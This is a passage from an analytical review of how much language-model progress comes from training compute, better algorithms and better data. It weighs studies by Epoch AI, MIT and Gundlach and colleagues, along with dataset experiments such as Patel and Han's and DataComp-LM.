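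This is better evidence about the models behind the frontier than about the frontier itself. A developer who trains a small model on the answers of a larger one can match much of its skill with little compute, and the count leaves out the compute that went into the larger one. The method is also unreliable when there are few models to fit a trend to. In a review written for Epoch AI in 2026, Anson Ho notes that the estimate for one capability level implied that the compute needed to reach it fell 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 reached the level of xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which would amount to 244-million-fold progress if that rate continued for a year.

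Ho also reviews a model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) and gives his own best guess for all training, including post-training.

| Estimate | Covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, after an update of the data |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
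| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up, with post-training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a rate as high as he estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He suspects that much of the gap comes from better data, along with a few inventions whose benefit grows with compute. He is confident that progress is at least several-fold a year partly because of simpler comparisons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

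### Frontier models and small models

The study that gives compute the most credit is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and excludes reasoning models, which use much of their compute at run time. It measures performance by scores, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects.

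Mertens and colleagues converted each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress that all developers share. It rose by 0.69 from the first period, which ended in September 2023, to the last, which began in July 2024. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88 powers of ten, so shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The developer term measures lasting differences between companies, the "secret sauce" of the title. Including it partly answers Whitfill's objection, because a company with consistently better methods no longer distorts the estimated effect of compute. It can't correct for a company that gives the most compute to its best recipes.

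The fit can then divide the change between any two models into parts. The table compares two such changes. The first is from the best model of the first period to the best model of the last period. The second is from an early model that passed a modest score of 15% to the smallest later model from a major developer that also passed it.

| Change in log-odds from | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
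|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the score rose from 30% to 85% while compute grew about 5,000-fold. The added compute alone would account for more than the whole gain. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, which is the basis for the study's headline figure of 80% to 90%. Small models, by contrast, improved while using less compute. Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and the developer's own techniques contributed about equally to the reduction. The study also reports an 8,000-fold reduction in compute, a figure that includes small developers.

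Both results can be true because a developer who wants the best model in the world adds compute to the latest methods, while one who wants a cheap model uses the same methods to save compute. Companies also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute, as do models from the same company. Microsoft got as much from its compute as small developers would from 60 times more, while for DeepSeek the factor was 2.3. Among models from the same major developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well with their compute as those at the 10th would with 41 times more. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained.

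The frontier result of −1.3 looks less secure than it first seems because it compares two models that were both unusual for their developers. By the study's coefficients, Llama 2 70B scored as well as a typical Meta model with about 13 times as much compute, while GPT-4.5 scored only as well as a typical OpenAI model with about a quarter as much. GPT-4.5 may have been inefficient, or the study's figure for its training compute may be too high. OpenAI has not published that figure, so the study relies on an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP. Or extra compute may improve scores less at the largest scales. Among large models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, not 0.79.

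These possibilities change the estimate considerably. With the slope of 0.47, compute accounts for about 68% of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 also used a tenth of the assumed compute, the share falls to about half. Llama 2 70B is a doubtful starting point too, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the first period, so Llama 2 70B was never the world's best model. A comparison that began with GPT-4 would probably show much less growth in compute.

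Mertens and colleagues still found that compute was the main source of frontier gains when they dropped every model with an outside estimate, when they used a mathematics test instead, and when they added ten reasoning models, although adding those models reduced compute's share. These checks support the finding, but the data end in March 2025, and developers have since relied much more on reasoning models.

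### How much of the growth in compute came from better hardware

People who credit AI progress to "hardware" may mean that chips got better, or only that developers used more of them. Developers can increase training compute by buying more chips, using faster ones, or training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in leading models' training compute to the number of chips, or 48% if it counts only the top five models. The share of chips' rated speed that developers achieve has risen too slowly to add much to this growth.

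Longer training runs account for roughly another third of the growth since 2018, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. Faster chips account for the remaining quarter or so. Training time has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that leading developers would reach around 2027.

Faster chips may also cost more, so growth in performance can be compared with growth in spending. A survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, summarised by Human Progress, found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost doubled. Performance per dollar therefore grew 1.25-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 76% of the growth in performance and cheaper computation for 24%.

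If compute accounts for 58% of progress in language models, as in the arithmetic above, and better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute, then better chips account for about a seventh of the total. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures cover different periods and were estimated in different ways. But it suggests that compute contributed mostly because developers spent far more on chips and ran them for longer. The chips themselves improved more slowly than the learning methods did.

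GPT-5 does not fit the inputs claim easily. Earlier GPT releases each used about 100 times more compute than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably broke this pattern, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. On the combined scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 at its highest setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap as large as a typical year of frontier progress. With their average value of k, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times more training compute to match GPT-5's score.

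If a model outperforms an earlier one but used less training compute, more training compute can't explain the gain. Better learning doesn't necessarily explain all of it either, because GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers, which uses compute that the comparison doesn't count. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably not repeat GPT-5's drop in training compute.

The compute of the final training run also excludes the compute a laboratory used to develop the training recipe. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI summarises. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an analysis which found that final runs make up a minority of research and development spending on compute. The analysis included new evidence from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

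Some of the progress that these studies attribute to algorithms may therefore be due to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecasting model assumes that investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. This would explain why the two have risen together for so long, and slower growth in compute would then also slow the discovery of better methods. This supports the view that compute drives progress, but not the view that learning has stood still, because a better learning algorithm is still better even if it took thousands of expensive experiments to find.

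## Retraining old and new model designs under equal conditions

Experiments can directly measure how much compute a new model design saves, which statistical studies have to infer. Researchers train an old design and a new one on the same text, tune each one, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent gain is the old design's compute divided by the new one's.

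Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to look for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models. They have since revised their results, and the revised analysis stops at 2023 and finds a smaller total gain. Figures from the first version still circulate. For example, a post from the team's laboratory, MIT FutureTech, attributes 91% of the gains at the 2025 compute frontier to two innovations.

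### Reverting one component at a time

The team began with ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to see what it contributes. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component for an older one, adjusted the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights), and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Models at this loss are very weak, giving the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

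| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Turns measured errors into weight changes | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Changes the function that the network's units compute | 1.17 |
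| Newer learning-rate schedules | Vary the step size during training | under 1.05 |

Papers that introduced a component generally reported larger gains than these tests or later papers by other teams.

The combined gain is also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, similar to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9 times, while multiplication predicted 21.7. The team compares this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Parts designed to work together lose more when they are replaced one at a time, so multiplying published improvements together overstates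 progress.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the combined figures come from lines fitted to many runs. Individual training curves give 2.7 for the retro transformer, much closer to the prediction, and 5.9 for the LSTM.

Small models cannot account for a 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues reached a total gain of only 76-fold, even after including other papers' estimates for improvements they did not test themselves, such as a factor of 3 for better datasets.

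### Gains that grow with compute

The next experiment varied the scale. The team trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers of many sizes on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. For each design, they fitted

L = 1.9 + A / C^α

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

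When a modern transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow about 24-fold (10^(0.093/0.067)) to improve as much, so the transformer's compute advantage grows 2.4-fold. The retro transformer's compute must grow only about 11-fold. The gain from moving from LSTMs to transformers therefore depends strongly on scale, while the gain from later refinements is roughly constant.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting how additional compute was divided between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of it on larger models. The Chinchilla study later showed that model size and data should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the gain from this correction, rather than training models to measure it. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023, Kaplan's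 rule would train a model of about 50 billion parameters on less than one token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The calculated gain at that scale is a factor of 3.7, but this uses the original Chinchilla constants, which came from a faulty fit. With the corrected constants, the factor is about 2.4.

Extending the fitted lines to the 2023 frontier gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
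|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla proportions | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The abstract still gives the total as 6,930. A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The team suggests that this gap could come from better data, better tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), many small innovations, or an error in the measured slopes.

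At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring in ten years. This seems to contradict the MIT study of 809 models, which found that better techniques mattered most below the frontier. But that study measured test scores, so its results also reflect better data and training on larger models' answers. Its small models were also far larger than any in these experiments.

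### Progress depends on the comparison

If the gain from a single innovation grows with compute, it can look like a series of discoveries. Suppose laboratories had switched to the transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except to increase compute each year. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing. A statistical study that assumes the same gain at every scale could count that growth as continuing algorithmic progress.

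Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, while a dense model uses all its weights for every token. The series becomes about 63% more efficient a year when measured against LSTMs, but its rate of progress against dense transformers is 0%, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of 2. The models are the same in both comparisons, and neither figure measures how quickly researchers found new ideas.

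The 0% figure depends on mixture-of-experts models having the same advantage at every scale, which is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's announcement of its results, reads a third paper as showing a 3-fold gain when one in eight experts is active and a 6-fold gain when one in 32 is.

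By the commenter's figures, these gains would save compute but no data. The model with a 3-fold gain also does best with three times as many tokens per active parameter, so if it matches a dense model with a third of the compute, it uses a third as many active parameters and the same amount of text. The change from LSTMs to transformers, however, seems to have improved sample efficiency somewhat, although Gundlach and colleagues did not design their experiment to measure this. They gave all their scaling runs the same number of tokens per parameter, so the amount of text grew roughly with the square root of compute. An LSTM that needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer would therefore have needed about 2.8 times as much text.

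Replacing the 22,000-fold estimate of algorithmic gain with 3,360-fold raises compute's share of progress only from 58% to 63%. The source of the algorithmic gain matters more for the claim that progress comes from inputs. Under the new estimate, most of that gain comes from the transformer, invented in 2017, whose value kept growing because developers kept buying more compute. That compute would have achieved far less without the transformer, so the gain is a real improvement in learning, but it doesn't show that learning algorithms kept improving after 2017.

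It also follows that progress would have been slower if compute had stopped growing. Using the first version's figures, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the switch to the transformer.

More compute may also make good designs easier to find. According to Forethought, if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM in 2026, because it might still be 100 times more efficient than the LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. The difference is easier to miss at small scales.

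### Whether the extrapolation holds

The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so applying the result to 2023 means extrapolating across five powers of ten. The margin on each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, but small errors in the exponents matter greatly over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't hold that loss fixed, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more informative because the extreme cases in the wider one don't match the losses the team observed.

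Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, largely accepts the argument about scale, but he calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the way gains depend on scale might change at larger scales. He would like someone to repeat the experiment with more compute.

A poorly configured LSTM could exaggerate the difference between the two designs. The team tuned the learning rate for each design separately and tried giving the LSTM a second layer or dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training, but either change made it worse. Still, researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. The LSTMs in the scaling runs also had a single layer and grew only wider, while the transformers grew deeper too. Better settings can overturn results like these. For example, researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was much worse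 than the Adam optimizer for transformers, until a 2025 study found that the difference nearly disappeared with very small batches of data.

However, the tests used passages of only 128 tokens, so they show little about how well each design uses long documents. Counting FLOP also misses changes that make training more stable or reduce the time chips sit idle.

The experiments also used one dataset and measured only how well a model predicts text. They did not test better data, post-training or any innovation after 2023. Some later methods may depend on scale even more. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Forethought therefore expects its benefits to grow with scale, but found no study that measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes as scale increases. Ho similarly suspects that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of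 time.

Some innovations become less useful at larger scales. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but not in large ones. Small experiments can therefore exaggerate the benefits of some innovations and fail to show the benefits of others.

### Two sizes of GPT-2

A smaller study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), illustrates both problems. It examined whether chip restrictions could stop AI progress. It divided innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale, and argued that compute-independent advances would continue without more hardware.

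They trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the changed model needed to match it. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
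| FlashAttention, which moves less data within the chip | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which shares some calculations to save memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three are the advances the study calls compute-independent, yet their combined gain nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, they would contribute little at the frontier, but two model sizes are too few to show whether it would.

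The results for the larger model also contain an inconsistency. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, 3.42 against 3.54, so by the study's definition its gain should be above 1, but it is reported as 0.96. The same is true of multi-query attention, by a smaller margin. The apparent recovery of these two methods at larger scale is therefore weak evidence.

FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 but did not change the number of steps needed. A FLOP comparison would therefore show no algorithmic gain, even though a laboratory that rents chips by the hour would save a third of the rental cost.

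Sanderson and colleagues also used the translation results in the original transformer paper to estimate that the transformer was 20 to 50 times more efficient than its rivals. Forethought reports an extrapolated gain of about 91 times for the compute used in 2017, based on the first version of the LSTM experiments. The two estimates are within a factor of 5, which is mildly reassuring, but the tasks differed and one of the rivals was an ensemble of convolutional networks, not an LSTM.

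### How much has improved since the transformer

In February 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used the LSTM experiments to argue that the core learning algorithm has improved surprisingly little since 2018. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that all later changes to designs and optimisers together gave about a 10-fold gain over a well-tuned transformer, or 30% a year. He attributes up to 3-fold to mixture-of-experts models and less than 1.5-fold to five changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and he guesses 2-fold for everything they left out.

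Byrnes lists other kinds of progress separately: better data, methods for handling longer inputs, better use of chips, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning. He thinks chip use can't keep improving exponentially, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. He also says he wrote quickly and has never trained a language model.

As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy reported that it matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight chips, for $73. He put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000. That is a roughly 600-fold fall in seven years, which Byrnes splits as follows:

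- cheaper hardware: 6-fold
- better learning algorithms: 5-fold
- better use of the hardware: 2.5-fold
- better data: 8-fold

These factors multiply to 600, but only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. Byrnes chose the others to show that his account could fit. A 10-fold gain from algorithms and a 4-fold gain from data would fit equally well. A better test would hold the data fixed, as the NanoGPT speedrun does. In this public contest, people try to train a GPT-2-sized model to a set loss on a set dataset in the shortest time. Even there, better use of the chips also shortens the time.

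Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a much higher rate. In a January 2025 essay, he guessed that algorithmic progress was worth about 4-fold a year, up from the 1.68-fold his team had estimated in 2020, which is the rate implied by Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. He described improvements as "compute multipliers", where a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach the same score for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10.

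A 4-fold gain each year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds impossible to reconcile with how little the transformer has changed. Commenters objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes answered that three of the very large multipliers would already produce a 1,000-fold gain, so Amodei must believe the total gain is at least 3,000-fold.

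He suspects that some of this is double counting. If a new chip can calculate with less precise numbers, for example, engineers may have to adapt the training method before they can use it. A laboratory could record the saving as an algorithmic gain, while an outsider would already have counted it as better hardware. Amodei's wording offers some support for this, because he measures multipliers in money and adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. If his 4-fold rate includes hardware that becomes 1.3 times cheaper per calculation each year, about 3-fold a year remains for everything else. That is still far above Byrnes's 30%, but the remainder could include better data, which Byrnes counts separately.

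One commenter replied to Byrnes with a list of many techniques in recent models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that the LSTM experiments did not test, and argued that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gives about a 2-fold gain by itself. The commenter also pointed out that large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' rated speed since 2019, so better programming has mostly offset the difficulty of connecting more chips. Byrnes accepted several of these points and raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold. A member of the team behind the LSTM experiments replied that they consider newer optimisers, longer inputs and reinforcement learning important, but that the team left them out because it wanted to explain progress only up to 2023.

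Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because it saves compute if it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. Byrnes replied that he was disputing particular claims about training efficiency and did not mean to dismiss other kinds of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run.

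Recent progress is hard to explain mainly by scale-dependent designs, which gain value only as training compute grows. Ho noted in Epoch AI's review that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks improved data is probably a better explanation.

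## Changing the training data while keeping the design fixed

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better data. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that better data accounts for much of this supposed progress in language models, and that forecasters should track compute, algorithms and data separately. He compared Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. By his account, Qwen3 is far better despite having nearly the same design and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic data (text generated by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

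Millidge likened this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. Developers pick data that resemble the tasks they care about, so scores on those tasks rise. He guessed that Llama 2 would still beat newer models on knowledge of obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures. He did count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a real algorithmic advance, though one that depends heavily on data.

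Millidge offered no detailed evidence and said that he was arguing from experience. But he proposed a test that would take an old and a new recipe (the model design and training procedure) and train each one separately on old data and on new data, with the same compute every time. He expected most of the gain to come from the data.

Jack Morris, another AI researcher, made a broader claim in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, a 2025 reprint of his essay. He lists four breakthroughs and ties each to a data source that nobody had used at scale before:

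- AlexNet made use of ImageNet's labelled photographs.
- Transformers made use of the text of the web.
- Training on people's ratings made use of human judgments about which answers are good.
- Reasoning models made use of "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer.

Morris argues that the methods date from the 1990s or earlier, and that other designs would have worked if nobody had invented AlexNet or the transformer. He cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it matched a transformer trained on the same data. He infers that a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it.

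Two designs that reach the same score don't establish such a limit, because a third might do better. The history of image recognition also only partly fits Morris's account. The ImageNet competition began in 2010, and the older methods entered in its first two years did much worse than AlexNet did in 2012. If the LSTM experiments extrapolate correctly, training on the web's text with LSTMs would have taken hundreds of times more compute by 2023. Morris may be right that someone would have found another suitable design, but the data would have been much less useful until then.

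### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge proposed in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText is a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb's makers started from scrapes of the whole web and trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

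Patel and Han trained the combinations from scratch with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They gave every model the same tokenizer and maximum input length, and looked for the best split between model size and data at each compute budget. They couldn't compare losses because the models had learned from different text, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They measured the gain from a newer ingredient by how much less compute a model needed with it to match the score reached with the older one.

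At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching to the newer recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The recipe's smaller effect is unsurprising, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual design changes contribute less than a 1.5-fold gain.

Patel and Han also measured the joint gain from moving from the 2019 recipe and dataset to those of 2025. It was 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. If the two separate gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. Random error is unlikely to explain the difference, because the product is still about 26-fold when both separate gains are at the low end of their published ranges, while the joint gain is about 20-fold at the high end of its range.

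So the two gains seem to overlap, and the credit depends on which one we count first. If Patel and Han measured each separate gain from the 2019 starting point, the division looks like this:

| | Data counted first | Recipe counted first |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from data | 12 | 4 |
| Gain from recipe | 1.25 | 3.7 |
| Joint gain | 15 | 15 |

On a logarithmic scale, data account for 92% of the joint gain in the first column and 52% in the second, with a Shapley average of 72%. Data account for more than half of the gain either way, but the recipe's share could be anywhere from 8% to 48%.

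This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the two effects are mostly independent. That statement is based on a separate analysis of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, in which adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. A high percentage here is weak evidence of independence. Suppose the gains build up evenly across a seven-by-seven grid and overlap just enough to turn a 44-fold gain into a 15-fold one. Adding the two effects would still explain about 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the gain, because most of the 49 combinations lie far from the corner where the overlap is greatest. The actual analysis also used only one training run per combination, so some of the unexplained 12% is noise.

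The overlap may come from how they measured the gains. The newest recipe and data together could match the 2019 result with about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, and newer designs may help less when training uses so little compute. Patel and Han note that some of the changes in OLMo-2 matter mainly at larger scales.

They also warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was making very large training runs possible. As models, inputs and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and communication between chips slows the run. Much of the research removed those obstacles, most of which don't arise in an experiment with at most 10^19 FLOP.

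The experiment measures the effect of text quality better than the effect of quantity. By the Chinchilla proportions, a model trained with 10^19 FLOP should have about 290 million parameters and use about 6 billion tokens, while even OpenWebText has about 9 billion. The larger size of later datasets was therefore unlikely to help by itself. Most of the datasets were also selections from the same web crawl. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, text written by experts, or newly collected sources.

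What counts as good data also depends on the tests. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such documents don't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of legal or scientific knowledge. The 2021 recipe, GPT-NeoX, scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget even though it predicted web text better.

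### Whether careful selection still helps large models

Patel and Han suspect that better data helps their small models more than it would help large ones. A small network has little capacity, so poor text crowds out useful text, while a large one may have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) compares datasets on much larger models while keeping the training recipe fixed. Jeffrey Li and colleagues supplied a pool of 240 trillion tokens from the web, standard training recipes for models with 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and 53 tests to evaluate the trained models. Participants may change only the data. The most effective step was scoring each page with a classifier and keeping the best tenth. The ranking of datasets on small models largely held on larger ones, which suggests that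 better data kept helping within that range.

With the resulting dataset, the team's 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well across the tests as Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less training compute. The 6.6-fold figure probably overstates the gain from data. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2.6 trillion for the DataComp-LM model, and extra text adds little to a model of that size. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, if the two models had trained on text of equal quality, Llama 3 8B's loss would be less than 0.04 lower than the DataComp-LM model's, so the better dataset had to make up only that difference.

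*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested how strictly to filter training data at different scales. Keeping only the top 3% of pages gave the highest scores at small compute budgets, but the best filter became progressively lighter as compute grew. No model read the same text twice, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. Larger models seem able to learn from noisier, more varied pages.

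However, the shift towards lighter filtering was much more gradual when the study kept model size fixed and only trained for longer. Careful filtering may therefore stay useful for longer in small models trained past the compute-optimal point, provided that enough good text remains.

Researchers still use the DataComp-LM setup. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) used it to train models with 412 million and 1.4 billion parameters, testing whether links between web pages can help choose training text. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) supplies matched reference runs so researchers can compare datasets throughout training as well as at the end. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), a newer kind of successor, tests the models that prepare the data. It has language models construct training data and judge its quality, then measures how well other models perform after training on it.

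None of these tests has measured how much better data are worth at the scale of a frontier training run.

### Equal preparation for the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much of newer models' advantage comes from training that prepared them for the type of question on a test, by giving old and new models the same preparation. The paper is concerned with legitimate practices, such as adding question-and-answer text to pretraining or choosing a data mixture because it raises test scores, rather than cheating with leaked answers.

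"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, from before and after November 2023. It covered 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and adjusted for pretraining compute. The newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

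Next, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved greatly and newer ones much less, which left the two groups' scores level.

The team also varied the format of the questions. In a "cloze" test, the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing the model a list of options.

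| Test and format | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | not reported |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions), multiple-choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | not reported |
| HellaSwag (common sense), multiple-choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | not reported |

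Newer models had a clear advantage on ARC and HellaSwag only when the questions were in multiple-choice form. If they had memorised the answers or known more, the advantage should have appeared in the cloze format too. In a further check, fine-tuning only the older models produced gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the real ones. Training all the models on the task then removed those gaps too.

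Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that the adjustment shrank the apparent advance of the best models at each level of compute sixfold. This strongly supports Millidge's comparison with the Flynn effect, at least for models of that period. It also weakens the case for crediting better designs or generally better data, since neither seems to have given newer models much more ability per unit of compute.

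Some progress may be hidden, though, because developers have more recently trained smaller models for longer, which uses compute less efficiently. The team found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters and used similar training compute, with about 2 trillion training tokens. If the two models' training text and methods were equally good, the corrected Chinchilla formula would predict a loss about 0.06 higher for Llama 3 8B. Since it did about as well, something other than compute probably improved, although loss and test scores don't correspond exactly.

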